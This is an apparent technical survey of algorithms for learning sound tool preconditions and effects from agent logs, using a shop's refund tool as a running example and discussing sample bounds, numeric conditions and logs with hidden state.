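Juba and colleagues' algorithm, SAM, avoids the problem by learning lifted actions. It replaces the objects in each call with the names of the tool's parameters. Suppose issue_refund takes an order and a customer, and the agent refunds order 1042 to Ana. "Order 1042 is loaded" becomes "*the order* is loaded", and "Ana is verified" becomes "*the customer* is verified". After the same replacement in the next call, for order 1043 and Ben, the elimination rule can intersect the facts from the two calls.

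Lifting also removes many candidate preconditions from the start. In Stern and Juba's grounded version of the truck example, the first trajectory suggests that the truck can drive from A to B only when the package is in a particular place, and the learner needs a second trajectory to correct this. In Juba and colleagues' lifted version, driving has parameters for the truck and the two locations but none for a package, so the learner never considers the package.

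For agent tools this has a drawback as well as benefits, because the learner cannot find a precondition about something that isn't among the arguments. Many refund tools, for instance, would take only an order number. The auditor would then have to define V as a fact about the order ("the customer who placed this order is verified") so that the learner could connect it to the call. A requirement that the shop's own account has enough money would be easy to miss.

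SAM also assumes that no call uses the same object for two parameters. For example, an agent might call exchange_item(old, new) with the same shirt for both parameters, after which the shirt has the status "reserved". The tool may reserve the old item, the new item or both. A sound model must therefore forbid exchanges between two different items, unless both are already reserved. Another call may resolve the ambiguity. If the agent exchanges a shirt for a scarf and the scarf is not reserved afterwards, the tool reserves the old item. For cases that stay ambiguous, Juba and colleagues' extended algorithm splits the action into variants, each of which applies only where its effects are certain. The number of variants can grow exponentially.

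Calls made at the same time cause a similar ambiguity. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop where one customer buys an item while another browses it. The item is then listed as browsed, but the log doesn't show which action caused this. The same problem arises when a monitoring system records the state only at intervals, because all the calls within an interval look concurrent. Mordoch and colleagues' algorithm starts from the constraint that at least one of the calls whose arguments include the affected objects must have had the effect. It then looks for other records that rule out one of these actions as the cause, such as a purchase after which the item was still not listed as browsed. If it finds none, it leaves the ambiguous actions out of the model.

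### Conditions that a plain list cannot express

The soundness proof assumes that the real preconditions are a list of conditions that must all hold. Without this assumption, the model can be wrong. Suppose the shop changes its rule so that issue_refund requires F and either W or M, so a manager can approve a late refund. One refund succeeds within the window without approval, and another succeeds outside the window with approval. The elimination rule crosses off both W and M, since each was false in one of the successes. The resulting model allows a late refund without a manager's approval, which the tool would reject.

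If the log also contains a failed call of this kind, such as call 3, the learner can at least detect the problem, because no plain list fits all three calls and the version space is empty. Wrong records can also empty the version space.

Juba and colleagues point out a simple remedy: treat either-or statements as candidates too. "W or M" was true before both successful refunds, so it remains a candidate, while W and M on their own are eliminated. The learner needs to limit the number of literals in a statement because the list of candidates grows quickly. With 50 fluents there are 100 single literals, but including pairs brings the total to 5,000 candidates. A learner that includes pairs could also express the refund agent's effective precondition with three steps, which was W and at least one of F and V.

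**Conditional effects** are harder. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a flu medicine that cures everyone but causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. The ordinary rule for effects fails because the medicine causes the reaction in only some patients. The paper's algorithm instead keeps a list of possible triggers for each effect. It crosses off every trigger that was present in a patient who took the medicine and had no reaction, and every trigger that was absent in a patient who developed one. If several triggers remain, the model allows the medicine only for patients who have all or none of them, or who already have the reaction.

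This works only if each effect has a single trigger and the number of literals in that trigger has a limit set in advance. Mordoch and colleagues prove that the number of examples any sound learner needs grows exponentially with this limit. Learning is easier for an agent that can experiment. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents a system that learns such effects from a limited number of interactions, even with noisy observations, by choosing actions that reduce its uncertainty.

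**Numeric conditions** are the hardest to infer. The simplest case is a range for a single number. If refunds succeeded 3, 11 and 26 days after purchase, a sound model allows them only from day 3 to day 26, even if the real limit is day 30. More examples will widen the range.

A refund tool might require that the refund is no larger than the amount paid, a condition that compares two numbers (x ≤ y). *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) shows that no algorithm can safely learn conditions of this kind. The same is true of an "or" between two single-number conditions, such as "the refund is under $20 or the account is over five years old". Safe learning here means that the learned condition never accepts a call that the tool would reject and, with enough examples, accepts nearly all future calls that would work, however those calls are distributed.

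Plotting each successful refund as a point, with the refund on one axis and the amount paid on the other, shows why x ≤ y fails this test. The learner knows only that some straight line separates the calls that work from those that don't. The convex hull of the points is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. For any new point outside the hull, a line could run between it and the hull, so a cautious learner has to reject the point. If the successful refunds all lie on a circle, every new one falls outside the hull of the earlier ones, no matter how many there are.

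In most shops, refunds don't lie on a circle. If most customers get back exactly what they paid, the points lie on a straight line, and the band soon covers nearly all of them. The result can therefore still be useful, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. Mordoch and colleagues' algorithm, N-SAM, uses the convex hull for its numeric preconditions and is sound whenever the real conditions are linear inequalities joined by "and". If the tool has refunded $20 of $40 and $60 of $80, for example, the model can also allow $40 of $60, which is halfway between. The original N-SAM needs at least n + 1 sufficiently varied successes to learn about n numbers, and otherwise treats the tool as unusable. An improved version, N-SAM*, can include a tool after a single success.

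An auditor can often avoid the problem by adding a fluent for "the refund is no larger than the amount paid" and computing its value for every call. The elimination rule can then treat the comparison as an ordinary literal, as it already does with W, which compares a number of days with a limit. But someone has to think of the right comparison beforehand. If the tool checks a quantity that nobody thought to compare, the learner has no literal for that check.

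## How many trajectories are needed

Four calls narrowed the refund tool's preconditions to two lists. A working agent may have dozens of tools, each of which could depend on any of a hundred facts, so an auditor needs to know roughly how long a log must be for the learned model to be useful. No length guarantees the exact model because, as Stern and Juba point out, a tool may never appear in the log, or the agent may call it in so few kinds of state that its preconditions can't be distinguished from facts that happened to be true at every call. They aim for a weaker guarantee and prove that the log it requires grows only modestly with the number of tools and facts.

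### Probably approximately correct

The weaker guarantee follows Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. Stern and Juba assume that tasks come from an unknown source, such as the customers who write to a shop. Each task has a starting state, a goal and a trajectory that reaches the goal, and the log is a random sample of these trajectories. When a new task arrives from the same source, a planning program uses the learned model to look for a plan. Any plan the program finds will work because the model is sound, so the only possible failure is that the model is too strict and the program finds no plan.

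In this guarantee, "approximately" means that the program may fail on a share ε of new tasks, and "probably" means that there is a chance δ that the log is so unrepresentative that the failures exceed ε. With ε = δ = 0.05, an auditor can be 95% confident that the model handles at least 95% of new tasks.

Stern and Juba prove that this many trajectories are enough:

m ≥ (2 ln d)|A| / ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)).

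Here m is the number of trajectories, |A| is the number of tools, |X| is the number of facts that describe the state, and d is the largest number of values any fact can take, which is 2 if they are all yes-or-no. The tasks can come from any source, and the learner doesn't need their goals as input, which is convenient because agent logs often omit them.

For an agent with 20 tools, 50 fluents and ε = δ = 0.05, the first factor is about 554.5 and the second is 50 + log₂ 800, or about 59.6. The result is roughly 33,000 trajectories. Changing one setting at a time gives:

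| Setting | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| As above | 33,000 |
| 100 fluents instead of 50 | 61,000 |
| 40 tools instead of 20 | 67,000 |
| δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05 | 36,000 |
| ε = 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 165,000 |

Extra confidence is cheap, but a lower failure rate is expensive.

### How the proof works

1. *Common tools get seen.* Count a tool as common if it appears in at least ε/(2|A|) of all trajectories, which is one in 800 in the example. The chance that m trajectories all miss a given common tool is at most (1 − ε/(2|A|))^m, and the theorem's m is large enough to push this below δ/(2|A|). Adding up over all the tools, the chance that the log lacks any common tool is at most δ/2.

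2. *Over-strict models get contradicted.* Count a model as over-strict if, in more than ε/2 of trajectories, it would reject a call to a common tool that in fact worked. The elimination rule can produce such a model only if the log contains none of those trajectories, since a single one would have removed the offending precondition. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε/2)^m, which in the example is 0.975 to the power 33,000, or about 10⁻³⁶³.

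3. *A union bound covers all the models.* Any particular over-strict model is very unlikely to survive, but there are a great many of them. The chance that at least one survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Stern and Juba count d^(|X||A|) possible models, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰¹ in the example. Even multiplied by this number, the chance remains far below δ/2.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the log contains every common tool and the model isn't over-strict. A new task can then have no plan under the model only if its trajectory uses an uncommon tool or calls a common tool in a state that the model rejects. Each of these happens in at most ε/2 of tasks. Otherwise, the model accepts every step of the trajectory, so the planning program has at least one plan to find.

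The count in step 3 is a little too low. For each fluent, a list of preconditions can require it to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, and the count leaves out the third option. Juba and colleagues include it in their later proof. Including it gives 3¹⁰⁰⁰ models and raises the bound from 33,000 trajectories to about 44,000, but the bound grows in the same way.

Few trajectories are needed relative to the number of models because each additional trajectory multiplies an over-strict model's chance of survival by 0.975 or less. A fifty-first fluent would multiply Stern and Juba's count of models by 2²⁰, or about a million, but about 555 more trajectories would make up for it.

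### Why much smaller logs can be enough

The number of trajectories the theorem gives is sufficient but not necessary. It has to hold for the worst-case source of tasks, and the union bound counts each over-strict model as a separate risk, even though one call can contradict very many models at once. For example, a single refund made without a manager's approval (M) eliminates every list that includes M.

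Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition. They gave it solved problems one step at a time and stopped when the learned model was equivalent to the real one. SAM needed only one trajectory in eleven domains and two in the twelfth, which is about parking cars. The number of calls ranged from one, for a sliding-tile puzzle, to 72, for parking 14 cars.

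Learning from agent logs will probably take more data than this, because the twelve domains are small, with at most seven actions and ten lifted fluents each. Juba and colleagues could also tell when to stop because they knew the real model, which an auditor doesn't. The amount of data needed also depends on what each record contains. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, SAM needed three calls. The gradient-descent system in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* was given action names without their arguments. It was wrong in all three test runs after 20 calls, and was right in all three only with 2,000.

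Lifting makes a much bigger difference than any of this. Stern and Juba's theorem counts grounded actions, so a shop with 10,000 orders has 10,000 separate versions of issue_refund and, with four fluents per order, 40,000 fluents. The theorem then requires about 11 billion trajectories to learn a single tool. Juba and colleagues' bound for lifted actions is

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2P ln 3 + ln(1/δ)),

where P is the number of ways to connect a fluent to a tool's parameters, added up over all fluents and tools. If a tool moves a truck between two locations, for instance, "the truck is at the location" counts twice, once for the origin and once for the destination. For issue_refund, P is 4 and the bound is 236 trajectories, however many orders the shop has. Juba and colleagues' own example, with three actions for moving, loading and unloading, needs 324.

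For the agent with 20 tools and 50 fluents, P is 1,000 if every tool connects to every fluent, and the bound stays at about 44,000. If each tool's arguments connect it to only ten fluents, the bound falls to about 8,800.

### Prediction and identification

A model can predict success on every task in a log and still have the wrong preconditions. The theorem covers only prediction on new tasks like the logged ones. The refund tool doesn't require V, but the agent always verifies customers first, so the strictest hypothesis, {F, V, W}, would still predict every outcome correctly over a million more of the agent's conversations.

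Identifying the true list of preconditions, which Aineto and Scala call convergence, requires particular calls, such as a refund attempt for an unverified customer. The source of tasks may never produce these calls.

In Mordoch and colleagues' tests of their numeric learners, false preconditions persisted even after many trajectories. In Driverlog, the truck domain, on average only 54% of the yes-or-no preconditions learned for each action were real after 20 trajectories, and the figure was no better after 80. Some of the false ones were harmless. A truck at its point of departure can't also be at its destination, so requiring it not to be there excludes nothing. But in Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, a rover could transmit its rock data under the learned model only if it also had equipment for analysing soil.

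The Minecraft domain is the clearest case. The goal was to make a pogo stick, so the agent never had one before any action in the data. The learner therefore made "doesn't have a pogo stick" a precondition of every action, and more runs of the same kind could not remove it. This precondition is wrong for every action in the game, though it does no harm when planning how to make a first pogo stick. Likewise, if a shop's conversations end with the refund, every tool in the log will seem to require that the customer has no refund yet.

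### Rare tools and rare states

The theorem's guarantee can hold even if the model contains no information about a tool that appears in fewer than one in 800 conversations. With 33,000 trajectories, a tool used once in 1,000 conversations will almost certainly appear, but perhaps in only 30 or so of them, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the preconditions inferred for it will be accurate. A tool used once in 33,000 conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing.

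The inferred preconditions can be wrong for common tools too, because ε is an average over all tasks. Suppose the agent closes accounts in 2% of conversations. A model that rejected all of those calls could still meet the 95% target. This makes the average a poor measure for a safety audit, since the most damaging tools, such as those that delete records or close accounts, are often among the least used.

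An auditor can instead apply the same argument to one tool at a time, using only the conversations that include it. With 50 fluents, there are 3⁵⁰ possible precondition lists, and about 1,160 conversations are enough to be 95% confident that the model accepts the tool's successful calls in at least 95% of future conversations that include it. With the refund agent's four fluents, about 150 are enough. But if a tool appears in one of every 1,000 conversations, collecting 1,160 that include it requires logging over a million.

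Rare states cause the same problem within a single tool. If only 1% of refunds involve a manager's approval, a model could reject every approved refund and still easily meet its target. The auditor couldn't then tell whether the tool rejects approved refunds or the log had too few examples of them.

### Learners that may try and fail

These numbers are for a learner that only reads what others have done. Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, asked how many interactions a learner needs if it can act for itself and sometimes fail. They wanted to learn descriptions of web services, a problem close to that of today's agent tools. STRIPS assumes a fixed set of objects, but a web service can return something new, such as a booking reference that the next call needs. They therefore extended STRIPS to STRIPS+WS, in which actions can create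 objects.

Their first result was that a learner can't efficiently learn STRIPS actions in general from raw experience. For example, if a tool works like a combination lock, only when 20 fluents all have the right values, each failed attempt rules out just one of about a million combinations and doesn't reveal which values were wrong.

Walsh and Littman found two ways around this. One is to limit how many preconditions a call can have. With 50 fluents and at most two preconditions, only 5,001 lists of preconditions are possible. A learner that tries a call whenever some remaining list allows it will fail at most 5,000 times, because every failure eliminates at least one list.

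The other is a teacher who provides a solution whenever the learner asks for one, which makes efficient learning possible without any limit on the preconditions. The elimination rule helps explain why. The first successful call to a tool leaves at most 50 candidate literals. If the learner asks for help only when it can't find a plan, every solution it receives contains at least one call that its model would have rejected. That call removes at least one literal or introduces a new tool. With 20 tools, the learner therefore asks at most 20 × 51 = 1,020 times.

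An operator's log resembles a set of solutions from a teacher, but the auditor can't request the most informative ones. The system in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* can seek out informative examples because it chooses its own experiments. It learned from fewer samples than earlier systems on planning benchmarks and a robot arm.

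### Numeric conditions

A single range can still be learned from a reasonable number of trajectories. Suppose issue_refund accepts orders up to a certain age. The learned range will cover at least 95% of future refunds if the log contains at least one order from the newest 2.5% of all orders that customers successfully return, and at least one from the oldest 2.5%. With about 150 refunds in the log, this is 95% likely. Conditions that require each of several numbers to fall within its own range are also learnable, and Mordoch and colleagues describe them as the strongest kind of numeric condition known to be safely learnable.

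Comparisons between two numbers, such as the refund and the amount paid, have no such bound. Mordoch and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data their convex-hull method needs "does not scale gracefully" in the worst case.

The experiments show how slowly a hull can expand to cover the valid calls. The test data mixed solved problems with random actions. In Minecraft, the learned model accepted only 3% of the valid calls after 60 trajectories. In a satellite domain, it accepted 13% after 80. Such a model can still be useful for planning, because a planner needs only one route to its goal. In Zenotravel, a domain about flying passengers between cities, the improved algorithm N-SAM* solved 75% of the test problems after a few trajectories, although its model accepted little more than half of the valid calls.

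### Assumptions that agent logs break

All of these guarantees except the limits of 5,000 failures and 1,020 requests assume that the trajectories are independent. If a faulty kettle leads 300 customers to ask for refunds in the same week, their conversations will be nearly identical, so the auditor has far fewer than 300 independent examples. Similarly, running an agent 50 times on one benchmark task produces 50 trajectories that all cover the same task.

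By the same reasoning that gave the 1,020 requests, a model that keeps learning from the log can wrongly reject at most 1,020 successful calls in total, regardless of their order or how similar they are. This is because each successful call that the current model would have rejected either removes at least one literal or is the first success for its tool. The limit applies only to the total, so the rejections could all be in next month's log.

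The theorem also assumes that the tasks and trajectories keep coming from the same source. This assumption can fail because a shop's customers want different things in December than in June. A new system prompt also changes the source, even if the customers and tools stay the same, because it changes the agent's trajectories. A model learned from an agent that always verifies customers may reject most calls from an agent that often skips verification.

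Every trajectory in Stern and Juba's setting reaches its goal, whereas agents often fail. Stern and Juba note that if the log contains only tasks that its agent could solve, the guarantee applies only to tasks of that kind. For an agent that solves 70% of its tasks, a 95% guarantee therefore covers 66.5% of all tasks. An auditor can still use the failed runs, because any successful calls in them help to shorten the lists of preconditions.

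When the planning program finds no plan, the chance that the task is actually unsolvable also depends on the share of tasks that are solvable. Suppose the program misses 5% of solvable tasks. If 70% of all tasks are solvable, about 10% of those for which it finds no plan do have a solution. If 95% are solvable, the figure is 49%. Reducing that 49% to 5% would require a miss rate ε of about 0.0028 and, by the theorem, some 600,000 trajectories.

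### What the bounds mean for effective preconditions

The theorem is about tools, so a task counts as handled if a program searching the learned model could find a plan for it, even if the agent in the log would not carry one out. For example, the refund agent might have every tool it needs and still enter the wrong amount.

An auditor also cannot apply the theorem directly to whole runs, with "the customer got the refund" as the outcome, because the elimination rule relies on one success being conclusive. If the agent succeeds with one in twenty orders paid partly by gift card, a single success removes "paid by a single method" from the list of candidate preconditions, even though the agent fails on 95% of the orders that don't meet that condition. An effective precondition depends on success rates, which take many runs to measure.

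The refund agent has four fluents, which give sixteen states. By a standard worst-case calculation, measuring every state's success rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence in all sixteen at once, takes about 1,300 runs from each state, or about 21,000 in total. That total is enough only if the runs are spread evenly over the states, which the agent's own behavior prevents. With 50 fluents there are 2⁵⁰ states, so almost none will appear even twice.

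The auditor therefore has to pool runs from different states, for example by comparing how accurately each possible list of preconditions predicts success. Estimating that accuracy to within five percentage points for every list over 50 fluents takes about 11,700 independent runs, ten times as many as for a tool that always behaves the same way. Because the accuracy is again an average over the logged runs, a list can predict success well overall and still be satisfied in a few states, such as those with gift cards, from which the agent nearly always fails. All these figures assume that the log records every fluent at every step, and gaps make them larger.

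## When the log hides part of the state

Real agent logs have gaps. A fluent is *masked* at a step if the log doesn't record its value there: the auditor knows that a customer must be either verified or not, but can't tell which. (Facts that nobody thought to list as fluents are a separate problem.)

The refund agent's log could have gaps for several reasons:

- The payment system may check whether the agent's account has permission to issue a refund of this size. The agent never sees the permission, only the refusal.
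- Other people use the same system. A manager may approve a refund on another screen between two of the agent's calls.
- The harness may cut long tool outputs to save space. If the purchase date comes at the end of a long order, the log loses it.
- The agent may never ask. If it doesn't look up the purchase date, the date isn't in the log.

Facts missing from the log can make a predictable tool look unpredictable. Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021), in *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, point out that the same action can have different outcomes in two states that look identical to the learner. If the log omits W (the order is within the refund window), two refund requests with matching entries can have different outcomes, with one succeeding and the other failing because its order was too old.

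### A fluent that the log never records

Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, extend the elimination rule to logs with gaps. They first show that some gaps prevent a sound model from allowing any tool call. Suppose the log never records V, whether the agent has verified the customer. However many refunds succeed, the log is consistent with the refund tool requiring V, requiring ¬V or ignoring V. A sound model therefore can't allow refunds to verified customers, because the tool might require ¬V, or to unverified customers, because it might require V. The same argument applies to every other tool in the log.

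In practice, an auditor would dismiss some of these possibilities, since no sensible refund tool requires the customer to be unverified. If the auditor rules out ¬V as a precondition and assumes that a refund doesn't cancel a verification, the model can again allow refunds to verified customers. But the model is then only as reliable as those assumptions, and the auditor still doesn't know whether the tool requires V.

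### Learning from values before and after a call

Le and colleagues' first algorithm, PI-SAM (for "partial information"), applies SAM's rules only to fluents that the log records both before and after a call. Under these rules, a literal that was false before a successful call is not a precondition, and if it then became true, it is an effect.

The first rule needs the value after the call because the call may have changed it. If a refund succeeds without a manager's approval (M), the tool doesn't require approval, but the learner still needs to know how the refund affects M. Suppose the log shows that M was false before the refund but has no value for it afterwards. The refund may have made M true, for instance because the shop's software marks every paid refund as approved. If the learner dropped M from the preconditions, the model would allow refunds without approval and predict that M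 stays false, which may be wrong. With complete records, extra preconditions make up for missing effects, but dropping a precondition without knowing the effect removes this protection.

This requirement is hard for agent logs to meet, because an agent that has just read the purchase date has little reason to read it again after the refund. However, an auditor who only wants to know what the tool requires, and doesn't need a model that predicts the next state, can apply the first rule to any value the log records before a successful call.

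### The price of random gaps

To guarantee that PI-SAM's model becomes useful, Le and colleagues need a condition, *bounded concealment*, that limits how much the log hides. A call that succeeds while a literal is false shows that the tool doesn't need that literal. For each such call, the log must record the literal's fluent both before and after the call with probability at least η.

Under this condition, the number of trajectories that is enough is

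m ≥ (1/(εη)) × ((2 ln 3)|A||F| + ln(1/δ)),

where |A| is the number of tools, |F| is the number of fluents, and ε and δ have the same meaning as before. This is the fully observed bound divided by η. The proof changes in only one place. An over-strict model used to be contradicted whenever a trajectory contained a call that it wrongly rejected, which happened with probability at least ε. Now the log must also record the fluent that matters, so the probability is at least εη.

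If the log records each fluent at each step with an independent probability p, then η = p², because it takes two recorded values to learn anything. For an agent with 20 tools and 50 fluents, and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows:

| Chance that the log records a fluent at a given step | η | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 44,000 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 54,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 176,000 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 489,000 |
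| 10% | 0.01 | 4.4 million |

To infer only the preconditions, an auditor needs just the value before each call, so an incomplete log requires 1/p times as much data as a complete one, rather than 1/p² times as much. When p is 30%, that is about three times as much data instead of eleven.

Le and colleagues' experiments match the formula closely. They took solved problems from standard planning domains, hid values at random, and counted the calls that PI-SAM needed to learn the preconditions correctly:

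| Domain | All values recorded | 30% recorded | 10% recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 563 |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 476 |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 355 |
| N-puzzle | 1 | 9 | 92 |
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 95 |

(The paper calls these percentages η and describes them as masking probabilities. But its results give η = 1.0 for full observability, so they must be the probabilities that a value is visible. The theorem's η is the square of these values.) The formula predicts increases of about 11-fold and 100-fold, and the measured increases are 9- to 11-fold and 89- to 95-fold.

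### Reasoning across several calls

PI-SAM ignores a lot of evidence. Suppose the log contains three successful refunds and records M only once for each: false before the first, false after the second and true after the third. PI-SAM learns nothing about M because the log never records M both before and after the same call. But the first refund shows that the tool doesn't require M to be true, the second that it doesn't make M true, and the third that it doesn't make M false. Together, they show that M isn't part of the tool's preconditions or effects.

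Le and colleagues' second algorithm, EPI-SAM (the E stands for "extended"), draws such conclusions and also reasons about stretches of several calls. If a literal is false at the start of a stretch and true at the end, and the log doesn't record its value in between, at least one of the calls must have made it true. If one of the calls made it false, a later one must have made it true again.

EPI-SAM rules out preconditions by contradiction. Suppose the log shows that a customer was unverified, the agent then loaded the order, and a refund succeeded, but it has no value for V between loading the order and the refund. Suppose also that other conversations show customers both verified and unverified right after the agent loaded an order, which means that loading an order can't change V. If the refund tool required V, the customer must have been verified by the time of the refund, and therefore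 also before the agent loaded the order. This contradicts the log, so the refund tool doesn't require V.

It may be clear from the log that one of two calls had an effect, but not which one, so the result can't always be an ordinary action model. EPI-SAM instead produces a *conformant planning* problem, in which a plan has to work under every remaining possibility without any checks along the way. Le and colleagues prove that EPI-SAM learns in polynomial time and that its formulation can solve every problem that any sound method can solve.

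Amir and Chang's SLAF instead keeps track of every possible combination of a current state and an action model. Suppose an auditor knows that refunds don't change whether a customer is verified, but doesn't know whether this customer is verified or whether the tool requires it. There are four possible combinations. A successful refund rules out the one in which the tool requires verification and the customer is unverified. If a later message shows that the customer was still unverified, the only combination left is the one in which the tool doesn't require verification. If it shows that the customer was verified, two combinations are left, and the auditor still doesn't know whether the tool requires verification.

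Listing all the combinations is infeasible for more than a few features, so Amir and Chang represent them with a logical formula. This let them learn some actions' effects exactly in domains with more than 100 features. One efficient version of their method can use failed actions, but it requires knowing the preconditions beforehand, and those are what the auditor is trying to find. It also requires observing every feature at least once every k steps on average, where k must be small because the running time grows exponentially with it. Another efficient version doesn't require the preconditions but assumes that every action succeeds.

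### What happens without a soundness guarantee

FAMA, a system by Aineto and colleagues, can handle logs with even larger gaps. It turns the learning problem into a planning problem whose solutions are action models that fit the logs. But many models may fit, and FAMA doesn't guarantee that the one it finds is sound.

Le and colleagues compared the precision and recall of the preconditions learned by FAMA and PI-SAM on ten planning domains. PI-SAM's precision was 100% in every domain, because its models are sound and so never allow a call that would fail. With 30% of the values recorded, FAMA's precision was below 100% in seven of the ten domains and as low as 77% in Transport, a package delivery domain. With 10% recorded, it was below 100% in eight.

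PI-SAM did surprisingly well despite its caution. With 30% of the state recorded, its recall for preconditions was at least as high as FAMA's in all ten domains. With 10% recorded, FAMA had higher recall in three domains and PI-SAM in two. Each test used only as much data as FAMA could handle before its results got worse or it reached a 60-second limit. More data can't make PI-SAM's model worse, but it may lead FAMA to switch to a different model that also fits. In the Blocks domain, going from three trajectories to five lowered FAMA's precision from 90% to 87%, while PI-SAM's recall rose from 90% to 92%.

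Le and colleagues didn't test the full EPI-SAM in this way because it doesn't output an ordinary action model. A simplified version, which lacks the soundness guarantee, had slightly higher recall than PI-SAM in several domains. In Transport with 10% recorded, for example, it reached 83%, compared with 80% for PI-SAM.

### Learning from the calls alone

Even when a log contains no states, we can infer something about them because the order of the calls limits what the hidden facts can be. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) presents an algorithm called SIFT that uses only the names of the actions and all of their arguments. In the paper's example, an agent picks up a package, moves to another cell, drops the package and picks it up again.

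SIFT tests guesses about hidden facts, such as the guess that each package has a yes-or-no fact that only picking it up and dropping it can change. SIFT assumes that an effect always changes the fact, so two successive changes to the same fact must go in opposite directions. The sequence of pick, drop, pick fits the guess about picking up and dropping, and a person would recognise the fact as "the agent is holding the package". SIFT rejects the guess that only picking up changes the fact, because two successive pickups would then have to change it in opposite directions, which a single action can't do. Each test takes time proportional to the length of the log.

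Gösgens and colleagues prove that SIFT recovers a model equivalent to the real one if the traces are varied enough. This is consistent with the impossibility argument, which doesn't assume that actions always change something and requires a sound model from any log, however limited.

The assumption is a problem for agent logs. If the refund agent sometimes verifies the same customer twice, SIFT will reject the guess that verification changes a fact about the customer and miss V. The refund window is even harder to find, because no call opens or closes it. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) excludes facts that no action changes from its definition of equivalent models, so a model could count as correct without including the window.

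Logs may also omit some of the objects involved in a call. The refund tool from the discussion of lifting takes only an order number, which makes it hard to learn a condition about the customer. SYNTH, the algorithm in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, solves this by searching for a description that picks out exactly one object, such as "the customer who placed this order". It can then consider "this customer is verified" as a precondition. For this to work, the log must record who placed each order, and the learner must be able to identify the missing objects one at a time.

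In tests on standard planning domains, the logged actions had on average half of their usual arguments. SYNTH's models agreed with the real ones in every check, but only after the researchers chose long enough traces and large enough problems. One version of the sliding-tile puzzle needed a 5 × 5 board because smaller boards led to false descriptions. SYNTH can also work without some facts about the state if the others determine them. For example, the puzzle's states don't have to include which cell is empty, because it is the one without a tile.

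SIFT+, the 2026 extension of SIFT, combines the two ideas and needs no states. In its tests, the logs contained about 55% of the arguments. Every learned model, across all 14 domains, correctly classified the 24 valid and 24 invalid action sequences used to test it. Learning took from two seconds to 31 hours. The guarantee again requires sufficiently varied traces, and the missing arguments must not depend on each other circularly.

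### Learning from images

Some agents operate websites through screenshots, so their logs contain images instead of lists of facts. Planning researchers have studied simpler versions of this problem using pictures of blocks, puzzles and packages.

*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents NeSyAM, a system that learns from a sequence of images, the actions between them and a full description of the final state. A neural network interprets the images, and a probabilistic model tracks which facts are true over time. For each action, the system classifies each fact as a precondition, an effect or neither.

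Kikaj and colleagues compared it with an earlier system, ROSAME-I, on six sets of images. They either left the images complete, hid random parts of them or hid the parts that the action affected. The first image was always complete. Out of 90 pairs in which the fact mattered and 101 in which it didn't, the systems classified the following numbers correctly, on average:

| Images | NeSyAM, fact matters | ROSAME-I, fact matters | NeSyAM, not involved | ROSAME-I, not involved |
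|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90 | 87 | 28 | 96 |
| Random parts hidden | 88 | 61 | 36 | 46 |
| Affected parts hidden | 89 | 68 | 24 | 59 |

NeSyAM performed almost as well when parts of the images were missing, because it looks for a sequence of states that makes sense as a whole. ROSAME-I interprets each image separately and then compares neighbouring states. But NeSyAM wrongly gave a role to most of the uninvolved facts. Kikaj and colleagues attribute this to learning only from successful actions, which leaves the same doubt about these facts as the refund log leaves about V.

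*Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) removes the actions from the log instead. The system gets the first and last states in full, an image of every state in between, and lists of the possible facts and actions. Neural networks predict the states, the actions and the action model. During training, an optimisation program regularly takes three or four sequences and finds the smallest changes that make the predictions logically consistent, and the networks learn from the corrected predictions. The system recovered the correct action model, apart from the names of the actions, in all six test settings, although its accuracy in identifying individual actions was as low as 81%.

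Neither system's model is guaranteed to be sound. The images in Xi and colleagues' tests also showed the complete state, whereas a screenshot of a shop's website shows only a small part of the shop's database.

### Why an agent's gaps are not random

Le and colleagues tested only random gaps. In an agent's log, the gaps depend on what the agent does, because an agent usually reads a fact just before using it.

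Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check for orders under $20. Out of 1,000 successful refunds, it checks the customer in 900, and all of them pass. To be generous, suppose the log shows that V is true before and after each of these 900 refunds. In the other 100 conversations, the customer is unverified and the log contains nothing about V. The auditor can't treat a missing check as "unverified", because a customer may have been verified by logging in or speaking to a colleague on the phone.

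The log records V for 90% of refunds, but for none of those in which V was false. Bounded concealment concerns only the calls in which V was false, so η is zero and no number of conversations is enough. PI-SAM will keep V as a precondition and reject 10% of the refunds that the tool accepts, twice as many as ε = 0.05 allows. If the gaps were random, η would be 0.9, and the bound for issue_refund with its four fluents would rise only from 236 conversations to 262.

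The model is still sound, but this kind of caution is dangerous for an auditor because the model lists verification as a precondition even though the tool has just sent money to 100 unverified customers. Only the agent's careless conversations could show that the tool doesn't check verification, but those are the ones with incomplete records.

EPI-SAM can't fix this if the log never shows that V is false. If the order lookup returned the customer's verification status, EPI-SAM could fix it by carrying that value forward to the refund.

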